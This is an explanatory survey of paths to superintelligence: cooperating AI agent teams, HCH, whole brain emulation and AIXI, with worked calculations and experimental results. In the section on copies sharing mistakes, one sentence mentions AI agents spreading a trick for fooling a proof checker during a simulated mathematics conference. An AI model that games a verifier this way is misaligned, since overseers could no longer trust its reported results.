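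## Superintelligence from many cooperating AI agents

An organisation of AI systems might be superintelligent even if none of its members is. Human organisations work somewhat like this. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, though no single engineer knows enough to do it. The extreme case is Bostrom's collective superintelligence. This route would require many AI systems about as capable as people and a way to get them to work together. It has been partly demonstrated. Teams of up to 10,000 agents have solved hard problems in mathematics, but nobody has shown that a team can outperform the best human organisations at most kinds of work.

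### How AI organisations could differ from human ones

A human organisation grows slowly because it has to find and train each new member, whereas a developer can copy an AI system in moments, along with everything it has learned on the job. Genewein and colleagues point out that an organisation could train one instance as a specialist, run as many copies as it needs, and halt them when the work is done. With enough hardware, the copies could also think much faster than people, and falling computing costs might make it possible to run a billion of them within a decade.

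People share what they know by talking and writing, which is slow and loses detail. Copies of one model could exchange complete records of their work, or average the changes that training makes to their weights. If a thousand copies each spent a day on a different customer's problem, each might start the next day with the lessons of nearly three years' work. But updating weights can damage older skills, so today's agent teams share files and written notes instead.

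Communication limits also shape how companies are organised. A chief executive can't read reports from 10,000 employees, so managers summarise them, losing some detail at each level. Current language models can take in several books in seconds. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would remove much of the need for a hierarchy.

### Central direction and markets

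In a centrally directed team, a lead agent divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. This works well if the lead understands the task well enough to divide it sensibly and recognise bad work. If it doesn't, its mistakes affect the whole team's work.

In a market, no agent needs to understand the whole task. An agent designing a battery might buy a chemical simulation from one agent and a patent search from another, choosing sellers by their prices and track records. If simulations were scarce, their price would rise and more agents would offer them. Genewein and colleagues think superintelligence could emerge from such trading without anyone designing it. But markets work badly when buyers can't judge what they are buying, and a wrong simulation may look as good as a correct one.

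*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early and influential account of a superintelligence made of many parts. Drexler objected that most earlier studies had pictured a superintelligence as a single rational agent pursuing goals, and he proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead. Each service does a limited task, such as translating a document, with limited time and resources. Some services develop new ones, so the collection could grow to cover nearly every task without any service having long-term goals of its own.

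Many readers took Drexler's proposal to mean a separately trained system for each task. Developers have since found that one language model can translate, write programs and answer legal questions. They build teams by giving copies of the same model different instructions, so the members of an AI organisation may be far less varied than the proposal suggests.

### Work that has to happen in order

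Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days. Ten of those days go to steps that each need the result of the previous step, and any number of agents can split the other 90 days of work equally.

| Agents | Days needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1× |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3× |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2× |
| 1,000 | 10.09 | 9.9× |

The first ten agents save 81 days, while going from 100 agents to 1,000 saves less than one. No team can finish in under ten days. In general, by Amdahl's law, if a fraction *s* of the work is sequential, *n* agents speed it up by a factor of

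1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

which can never exceed 1/*s*. Thinking faster does shorten the sequential steps, so on this kind of work an AI organisation's speed would matter more than its size.

The calculation also assumes that coordination adds no overhead. If every agent has to keep in touch with every other, eight agents form 28 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured this overhead in teams of agents that build applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. The experiment didn't measure how good the applications were, so eight is not necessarily the best team size.

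### Copies that share their mistakes

An organisation can also use extra agents to make its answers more reliable. Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and the agents' errors are independent. With three agents, the probability that all are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, so a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. This rises to about 75% with 11 agents and about 98% with 101.

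Copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to misunderstand the same questions. If one copy is right 60% of the time and all copies always give the same answer, 101 copies would also be right 60% of the time.

The copies probably share some of their mistakes but not all. Suppose every copy gets the same 30% of questions wrong, and each has an independent six-in-seven chance of getting any other question right. Each copy still scores 60% overall. A vote of 101 copies gets nearly all the other questions right, but it can never score above 70%, because voting removes only the mistakes that the copies don't share.

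Using models from different companies should help, though they have learned from much of the same text and probably share some errors. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how much copies of one model, given different instructions, gain from working together rather than separately. Human groups benefit from dividing up work and from their members' different specialities, while identical copies benefit mainly from dividing up work. Discussion can even make agents less independent, as when the trick of fooling the proof checker spread through the simulated mathematics conference.

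A reliable checker is a much better way to select an answer from many agents than a vote. If each of 500 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. A proof checker would pick out the correct proof, but a majority vote would almost certainly reject it.

### Controlled experiments on small teams

The most systematic comparison of teams with single agents comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They tried each model alone and in four kinds of team:

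- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- Centralised: a lead agent assigns the work and checks it.
- Decentralised: the agents debate with each other until they agree.
- Hybrid: a lead directs the agents, who can also talk among themselves.

Every arrangement had the same total computing budget, so each agent in a team could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table shows the change in average score compared with a single agent.

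| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, agents could look into different sources at the same time, and centralised teams raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. The *Minecraft* tasks were short sequences of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall. The team used much of its budget on messages, although one agent could do the whole job.

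A lead agent that checked the work limited the damage from mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra computation coordination failures caused, and by this measure errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents by their task-level measure.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could complete more than 45% of the tasks alone. Better models may therefore make teams unnecessary for many jobs, though there will be harder jobs to give them. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in the results.

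The equal budgets make the comparison fair but limit what the experiment can show about superintelligence. The experiment tested whether to split a fixed amount of computation among several agents. An organisation of a thousand agents would normally have a far larger budget than one agent, and might use it on work that a single agent could never finish in time. The experiment also used models from 2025, which were much less capable than those in the largest teams of 2026.

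### Large teams in software and mathematics

Software provided an early test of agent teams on longer projects. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler for the C programming language, using nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 worth of model use. The 100,000-line compiler could compile the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

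In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, but his proof left out many steps that experts could fill in. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write out every step in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

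The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researcher in charge moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the statements to be proved and how they depend on one another. Agents could use the graph to see which statement to try next, and could search for existing results to reuse. The researcher occasionally told them which parts of the proof to work on first.

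In November a team of one lead and 999 helpers repeated the feat in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, explains that the agents used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. At first, when all the agents shared one machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out, so each of the 1,000 agents got its own virtual machine.

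The larger team was about nine times as fast and used a third as many output tokens, or roughly two billion. At the price of $40 per million in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that output would cost a customer about $80,000. Team size was not the only change, because the agents also ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions, and 47 smaller results from the first project. People and earlier agents had already partly decided how to divide the problem, which is the hardest job in organising a large team.

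OpenAI used a still larger team to find the Navier–Stokes proof, which it announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The work took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all the agents ran throughout, that is about a hundred years of continuous work by a single agent.

A month later OpenAI released 372 more results on open problems, almost all from a single agent given a single prompt. These results show that one strong agent can do a good deal of research that might seem to need a team. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes *Scientific American* on the contrast with the Navier–Stokes team, which used millions of dollars' worth of computing. The problems were different, so the comparison doesn't show how much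 the 10,000 agents added.

Large projects don't always need a lead. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes the Station, where agents built on different companies' models choose their own research directions and write papers for one another. The agents obtained new results on five problems, including a way to arrange 604 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that all of them touch a central sphere. The Station resembles a scientific community more than a market, since the agents share their findings instead of selling them.

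All these projects had a reliable way to reject bad work, so agents could build on each other's results without having to trust each other. On tasks with no reliable check, such as planning a company's strategy, copies of one model could all approve the same mistake.

### HCH, the idealised limit

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version of such an organisation. A person, Hugh, is asked a question and can consult a machine that answers exactly as he would if he had the same machine. Consulting it is like asking another copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on without limit. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He meant it as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement, not a plan for building a system, but it also raises the question of how much a group can achieve when each member does only a little.

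Suppose Hugh has to prove a conjecture that is too hard for him. He might see that it would follow from three simpler statements and ask a copy of himself to prove each one. A copy who finds a statement too hard can divide it again among more copies. Each copy returns a proof to whoever asked for it, until Hugh has the three proofs he needs and can combine them.

If everyone asks *b* questions and there are *d* levels below Hugh, the total number of consultations is

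*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

If each person asks ten questions, a tree with one level requires 10 consultations, one with three levels requires 1,110, and one with nine requires 1,111,111,110. If everyone thinks for one day, answering one question with the nine-level tree takes about three million years of thinking in total. The work could finish in ten days if each person could ask all ten questions at once. If each question depended on the previous answer, no two people could work at the same time, and the answer would take three million years.

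Critics object that some insights can't be reached by dividing a problem into small questions. Nobody becomes fluent in calculus in a day, and a mathematician may need months with a problem before noticing something others have missed. A copy of Hugh with only one day can't develop that intuition, and a short written answer may not convey it.

Defenders reply that the tree as a whole can understand something that no member understands. Copies could also divide up the learning and pass on references to long documents that none of them reads in full. One optimist guessed that ten levels of people, with ten questions and one day each, could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but admitted that most people expected less.

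A mathematical version of the reply is harder to dispute. A Turing machine has a memory made of cells, and what a cell contains after step 100 depends only on what that cell and its two neighbours contained after step 99. A person who knows the machine's rules can work out a cell's contents by asking three copies of themselves about step 99, each of whom asks three more about step 98, and so on. Each copy does only a simple task, but a large enough tree of them can carry out any computation that ends, including an expert's thinking if a computer could reproduce it.

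This shows that the work can always be divided, but not that Hugh would know how to divide it. He would need to already have the right program or be able to recognise it. The method also requires absurdly many questions, about 5 × 10^47 at the bottom level for a computation of only 100 steps.

Most of those questions are repeats, because copies in different branches can't see each other's answers. If every copy could look up earlier answers, about 10,000 different questions would be enough. Real teams of agents can avoid repeating work by sharing memory, as the Fermat agents did with their graph and database.

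HCH also has problems that unlimited size doesn't solve. If every copy passes on the question unchanged, nobody ever answers it, so each copy has to pass on a simpler question than the one it received. The copies are also all the same person, so they have the same blind spots. If Hugh would accept a bad argument, so would every copy who checked it.

HCH is a formal ideal because it requires unlimited copies of a person who wait, frozen, while other copies answer their questions. Developers could approximate it by repeatedly training a model to predict what a person would answer with help from the model's previous version. Each round would add roughly one level to the tree of copies. However, the underlying model's ability to predict would limit how capable the result could be, and Christiano suspected that it would fall short even of that limit.

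## Emulating a human brain

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to reproduce a human brain in software so faithfully that the software thinks as the original did. The steps are to scan a brain, turn the scan into a model of every neuron and connection, and run the model on a computer. The main attraction is that nobody would have to work out how intelligence arises, only how the parts of a brain behave. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a worm and a fruit fly, and have built simulations that reproduce some of the animals' behaviour, but nobody has faithfully emulated any animal's brain.

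### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the idea into a technical plan after a workshop of experts in Oxford. It distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory.

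Current scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A nerve fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices that are 20 nanometres thick, so even with a very low error rate, the software can attach a branch to the wrong neuron.

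The second step requires deciding how much detail to include. Emulation is practical only if details below some level don't matter. Computers have such a level, which is why a program can imitate an old games console by reproducing its operations on bits without simulating its electric currents. In turbulent water, even the smallest movements affect the largest, so no detail can be safely ignored. Nobody knows whether a brain has such a level or, if it does, where it lies. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore estimated what emulating a human brain would require at several levels of detail.

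| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When neurons fire, and the state of each connection | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages and currents in small compartments of each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of signalling chemicals and metabolites | 10^25 | 1 million |
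| Single molecules | Where every molecule is and how it moves | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The electrophysiology figure, for example, is based on 10^15 compartments, each updated 10,000 times a second, with 1,000 operations per update. Most of the workshop's participants expected one of the first three levels to be enough.

Computers are now fast enough for the low end of this range. The Colossus 2 data centre can do very roughly 10^21 operations a second, about a thousand times what the spiking model needs and a tenth of what the electrophysiology model needs. However, AI chips run brain models inefficiently because the chips must store and exchange the states of so many connections. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that one leading chip of 2025 could do the arithmetic for a simple model of a mouse brain, but the model's one to two terabytes of data would not fit in the chip's 288 gigabytes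 of memory.

Supercomputers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but the connections between those neurons were not copied from a brain scan. One simulation of the human cerebellum, the part of the brain with the most neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time, so simulating a day of brain activity at that speed would take 19 months.

### From a human mind to a superintelligence

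An emulation of an ordinary person would have ordinary intelligence, but as software it could run much faster than a biological brain, given enough hardware.

A developer could also scan an outstanding scientist and run as many copies as the hardware allowed. Unlike copies of an AGI that only matches a median human, each would start as an expert. Scanning several people would give the copies different specialities and blind spots.

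Running many copies of an emulation at high speed could produce a collective superintelligence. To make a single emulation more intelligent than any human, developers would have to edit it, perhaps by adding neurons to its cortex or by changing how readily its connections strengthen. They could try each change on a copy and go back to the original if it failed. But people who had copied a brain without understanding it would have little idea which changes to try. Emulated neuroscientists might work on that problem at high speed, which would be a form of recursive self-improvement.

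### What researchers have mapped

In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. It covered the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. The project took 15 years, and the researchers traced the neurons by hand on printed images.

In 2024 the FlyWire project completed the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent 33 person-years correcting it. An earlier fly project had taken 11.2 hours per neuron. At that rate, the whole brain would have taken nearly 800 person-years.

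Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly map into a working model the same year. Each simulated neuron behaves like a leaky bucket. Incoming signals raise its voltage, the voltage drains away over time, and the neuron fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. The effect of one neuron on another is

sign × number of synapses × *w*

The sign is positive if the first neuron's chemical messenger excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. The last term, *w*, is a single number for the entire brain. The researchers chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then tested 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming, and 91% agreed with experiments on real flies.

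This is a remarkable result for a model with one adjustable number, and it shows that wiring alone carries a lot of information about function. But feeding and grooming are fairly simple responses to a stimulus, and the simulated neurons stay silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active.

Maps of mammalian brains still cover only small fragments. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. A map of a human sample of similar size, published in 2024, contained about 16,000 cells, and reviewers had fully corrected 104 of them when it came out.

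### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. Its chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that Eon had uploaded a fly.

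Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more cautious. The team, which included Shiu, had joined his brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, tastes and touches in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the model. The activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body then sets the fly's speed and direction. A real fly has more than a thousand such neurons, and the team chose by hand how strongly each of its few would affect movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The model doesn't include learning or hunger.

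Because the controllers already contain the walking pattern, the brain model doesn't have to produce it. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that even a random signal could look like fly behaviour after passing through such a body. The foundation supports brain emulation and worries that exaggerated claims will damage the field's credibility. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, who had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

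University of Washington researchers made a similar point in *The digital sphinx*. They attached a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly and trained another network to translate between the two. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Walking is therefore poor evidence for a brain model when a trained network can make up for the model's faults. The paper's reviewers pointed out that the researchers had not tested random wiring for comparison, so the worm's circuits may have supplied a useful rhythm.

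A better test would examine the model's internal activity. A real fly keeps track of its heading with a ring of neurons, and a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether Eon's model shows this pattern. A faithful emulation should show it without anyone having programmed it in. Until Eon publishes such a test, the best evidence for the brain model remains the earlier comparison with real flies, which tested the model without a body.

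### From a fly to a human

The table shows how the task grows. The data figures assume imaging at a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction. The costs assume $100 per neuron, which is Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for recent work on zebrafish larvae. That estimate covers everything from preparing the tissue to correcting the map. The imaging times assume 20 of the fastest electron microscopes, running day and night.

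| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume | 0.04 mm³ | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Image data | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2.4 billion terabytes |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Imaging time | 3 hours | 4 years | 9,500 years |

The cost estimate for a human brain is probably too low for today's methods, because a human neuron accounts for about 17 times as much brain volume as a zebrafish larva's, which leaves more to image and trace. Running each microscope costs $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, and for a human brain that alone would total $1.7 trillion to $8.3 trillion. Even the lower figure is more than the world spends on AI infrastructure in a year.

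Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would mean spending about one cent per neuron. The cost per neuron has fallen 165-fold in four decades, from around $16,500 for the first worm map to $100. It would have to fall another 8,600-fold to reach one cent.

Some cheaper methods are in development. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging the tissue until a light microscope can show details that once required an electron microscope. The research organisation E11 Bio has combined this with barcodes made from different combinations of 18 proteins. These give neurons up to 262,144 distinct labels, so software can match two pieces of a neuron even when the tissue between them is damaged. In a test on mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. Data storage is a smaller problem, since one compression method shrinks the images 128-fold without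 harming the tracing. AI has also greatly reduced the human labour of correcting maps, and automated research could speed up the rest of the work.

Cost is therefore a huge barrier but not a fundamental one. Preserved tissue doesn't decay before it can be imaged, and many laboratories can work on different pieces at the same time.

### Why a wiring map is not enough

Even a perfect map of a brain's wiring would leave out much of the information needed to emulate the brain. It would show which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but not how strongly or quickly each synapse acts, or how it changes with experience. Electron microscope images also contain little information about the chemicals that a neuron releases and responds to.

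Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans since 1986, but nobody has built a model that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has simulated basic crawling. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and can zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Its builders checked five representative neurons against direct electrical measurements. For the rest, they relied on similarities between neurons, and they adjusted the synapses until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

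In 2023 another team stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. Hundreds of these chemicals are neuropeptides, which no current model of the worm includes. Individual worms also differ in up to half of their synaptic connections, and it is unclear how much that affects behaviour.

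But the worm may be unusually hard to emulate. Most of its neurons send graded signals instead of firing, so small changes in voltage matter, and its bending body makes the neurons hard to follow under a microscope. For most of the time since 1986, researchers also lacked the tools to record or stimulate many neurons at once. The fly model did well, at least on simple behaviour, with far less biological detail.

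### Learning the missing numbers

Supporters of emulation expect recordings of brain activity and machine learning to fill in what the wiring map leaves out. The best example is a 2024 model of the fly visual system by Lappalainen and colleagues. They fixed the connections of about 45,000 neurons according to the map, then trained the unknown connection strengths and response times so that the network could detect motion in film clips. Although the researchers did not train the model on recordings of the real neurons, the simulated ones came to respond in many of the same ways, such as only to movement in a certain direction. When the researchers altered the wiring, the match got much worse.

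Passive recordings often fit several models. Suppose that two neurons always fire together and raise a third neuron's voltage by a total of four units. Connection strengths of 3 and 1 would explain this as well as strengths of 1 and 3. Stimulating one neuron alone would show which is right, and researchers can do this by genetically altering neurons so that light switches them on. The fly's brain has about 20 billion pairs of neurons, but only 0.01% of these pairs share a synapse. If neurons that don't share a synapse have no direct effect on each other, researchers need to measure only about two million pairs. The chemical signals in the worm suggest that this assumption will sometimes be wrong.

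Models that learn from activity alone need a lot of data. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. If the trend continues, predicting two minutes would take recordings from around 8,400 worms.

Researchers cannot record every neuron in a mammal's brain. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual neurons only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, just over 1% of the brain, and measure each one twice a second. In people, a single probe can record about a hundred neurons during surgery.

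Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn in small animals how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine its behaviour, and then to apply those rules to maps of larger brains. Emulating a human brain depends heavily on whether this works. If neurons of the same type follow consistent rules, researchers could study each type once instead of measuring 86 billion cells. Nobody has shown that rules learned from a fly would hold in a mammal. Researchers could test this with the MICrONS mouse tissue, because the consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living animal before mapping the wiring.

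Emulating a brain to create superintelligence is in one way easier than emulating it to preserve a particular person, because some errors would be tolerable. An emulation that had lost the original's memories might still think well. It would have to be able to learn, though, and a scan captures the brain at a single moment. Researchers still can't reliably track how connections grow and disappear in a living brain, which makes the rules of long-term learning especially hard to model.

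### Computers made of living neurons

Real neurons already follow those rules, so some researchers use them directly as computing hardware. In 2022 a team led by the Melbourne company Cortical Labs reported that cultures of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons had learned a simplified version of the video game *Pong*. The neurons grew on a chip covered with electrodes. Electrical pulses indicated the ball's position, and the activity of two groups of neurons moved the paddle up or down. The culture received a regular pulse after a hit and several seconds of random stimulation after a miss. The team expected the neurons to change their activity to make their input more predictable. Within five minutes the cultures were hitting the ball more often, although they still missed often. The team also called the cultures sentient, which the Carboncopies Foundation cites as an example of damaging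 hype.

A year later, researchers at Indiana University used an organoid, a small ball of brain tissue grown from stem cells, to tell speakers apart by their vowels. An ordinary program interpreted the organoid's activity. Accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% after two days of training.

Living neurons use very little energy, but they lack most of the advantages of software. They run at biological speed and need warmth, nutrients and protection from infection. Cultures typically survive for only months, and nobody can save what a culture has learned or copy it to another.

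Training neurons grown in a dish is crude. Experimenters can only stimulate the cells, often many at a time, and hope that the right connections change. They can't adjust each connection directly, as developers can with an artificial network's weights. The cells also lack the brain's reward system, which helps an animal learn from success.

The *Pong* cultures had about one hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain, and growing much larger ones is difficult. Oxygen reaches only a few hundred micrometres into tissue that has no blood vessels, so the cells in the middle of a large organoid die. Researchers are trying to grow blood vessels in the tissue or pump fluid through it. Electrodes on the surface of an organoid also can't reach most of its cells. Even a culture with 86 billion living neurons might not be intelligent, because a human brain gets much of its organisation from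 development in the womb and years of experience in a body.

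## AIXI, the mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Unlike brain emulation, which would copy an existing intelligence without a theory of how it works, AIXI is purely theoretical, because no computer, however powerful, can run it. Researchers use it mainly as a standard for thinking about real systems, and some argue that large language models are already moving towards it.

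### Predicting with every program at once

AIXI combines a method of prediction with a rule for choosing actions. The method of prediction comes from Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. Suppose a computer is printing a sequence of digits, and the task is to predict the next one. Many different programs could have printed the digits so far. Solomonoff's method keeps all of them, but gives shorter programs more weight. The total weight behind a sequence *x* is

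M(*x*) = Σ 2^−ℓ(*p*)

The sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting *p* would be 2^−ℓ(*p*). The predicted probability that a given digit comes next is M(*x* followed by that digit) divided by M(*x*).

Suppose the sequence so far is 1010101010. A 20-bit program that prints "10" forever fits it, and so does a 30-bit program that prints "10" five times and then only zeros. The shorter program gets 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight. If these were the only candidates, the method would predict that the next bit is 1 with a probability of 99.9%. A 0 would rule out the shorter program and leave only the longer one.

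The method learns from little data. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a limit on the method's total error for any sequence of binary digits that a program can produce. The error at each step is 1 minus the probability the method gave to the correct digit. The squares of these errors add up to at most 0.35 × K, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence (its Kolmogorov complexity). If K is 100 bits, the total is at most 35, so the method can give the correct digit a probability below 50% no more than 138 times, even if the sequence never ends.

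### From prediction to action

An agent also influences what happens next. In Hutter's model, the agent takes an action and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, which is a number. This cycle repeats until the end of a fixed lifetime. The agent knows neither how the environment works nor what earns reward, so it has to learn both. AIXI's rule is

next action = argmax_*a* max_*p* Σ_*q* 2^−ℓ(*q*) × V(*p*, *q*)

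- *a* is a possible next action, and argmax_*a* means the action that gives the largest result.
- *p* is a policy, a complete rule for choosing actions from what has happened so far. It must agree with the agent's past actions and begin with *a*.
- *q* is a program for the environment. The sum covers every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards the agent has received.
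- ℓ(*q*) is the length of that program in bits.
- V(*p*, *q*) is the total reward from now to the end of the agent's lifetime if it follows *p* and the environment is *q*.

AIXI weighs every possible explanation of its experience as Solomonoff's method does, finds the policy with the highest average future reward, and takes that policy's first step. It then receives a new observation and repeats the calculation.

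### A choice between two levers

Suppose an agent can pull a left or a right lever, and only three programs could describe the machine.

| Program | Length | Weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent pulls the left lever and receives 0.5, which rules out program B. Programs A and C have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of four to one, so A now has a probability of 80% and C has 20%.

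If the agent has one pull left, it pulls the left lever, which gives a certain reward of 0.5, because the right lever gives only 0.2 on average. With ten pulls left, always pulling left would earn 5. Suppose it tries the right lever first. If C is true (a 20% chance), it can earn 10 by pulling right every time. If A is true (an 80% chance), it gets nothing from the first pull and then earns 4.5 by pulling left nine times. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, so AIXI would try the right lever. With these numbers, trying the right lever first is better when at least five pulls remain.

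AIXI explores without a separate rule for curiosity. It does so when what it might learn is worth more than the reward it gives up, and it stops when it is sure enough.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments under this weighting. If a computer could simulate any physical process, as most researchers assume, the real world is one of those environments. The environments can include other people, changing rules and rewards delayed by years, all of which most theories of machine learning exclude.

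The theorem does not imply that AIXI does best in every environment. Hutter gives an example in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where every reward is 1, or to "hell", where every reward is 0. A second world swaps the results of the two actions. The agent has no information before it acts, so whatever it does first sends it to hell in one of the two worlds.

Solomonoff's limit on prediction errors doesn't carry over to actions either. A ten-digit code contains only about 33 bits of information, so a predictor that sees it repeatedly soon gets it right. But an agent that has to guess the code to open a lock, and is told only whether each guess is right, may need ten billion guesses.

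AIXI is also optimal partly by definition, because Hutter defined it as the agent that maximises this average. The theorem is informative only if the average is a good measure of intelligence.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter proposed in 2007 to use this average as a definition of intelligence. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

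Here μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for it, and V(π, μ) is the reward agent π can expect there, scaled between 0 and 1. An agent scores well by earning reward in many environments, especially simple ones, and AIXI has the highest possible score.

Genewein and colleagues use the measure to picture intelligence as a continuum, with human-level AI partway along, superintelligence further on, and AIXI at the end. This picture supports their view that nothing about the human level would stop progress there. They do not calculate scores for real systems, because nobody can compute the measure exactly.

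The weighting can be criticized for favoring simple environments so heavily. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits longer than another's gets about 10^30 times less weight. Curing a disease and running a company presumably involve very complex environments, so an agent could be useless at both and lose almost nothing from its score. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of usefulness in our world. Restricting the set of environments would make the score more relevant, but someone would have to decide which ones to include.

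### Too much to compute

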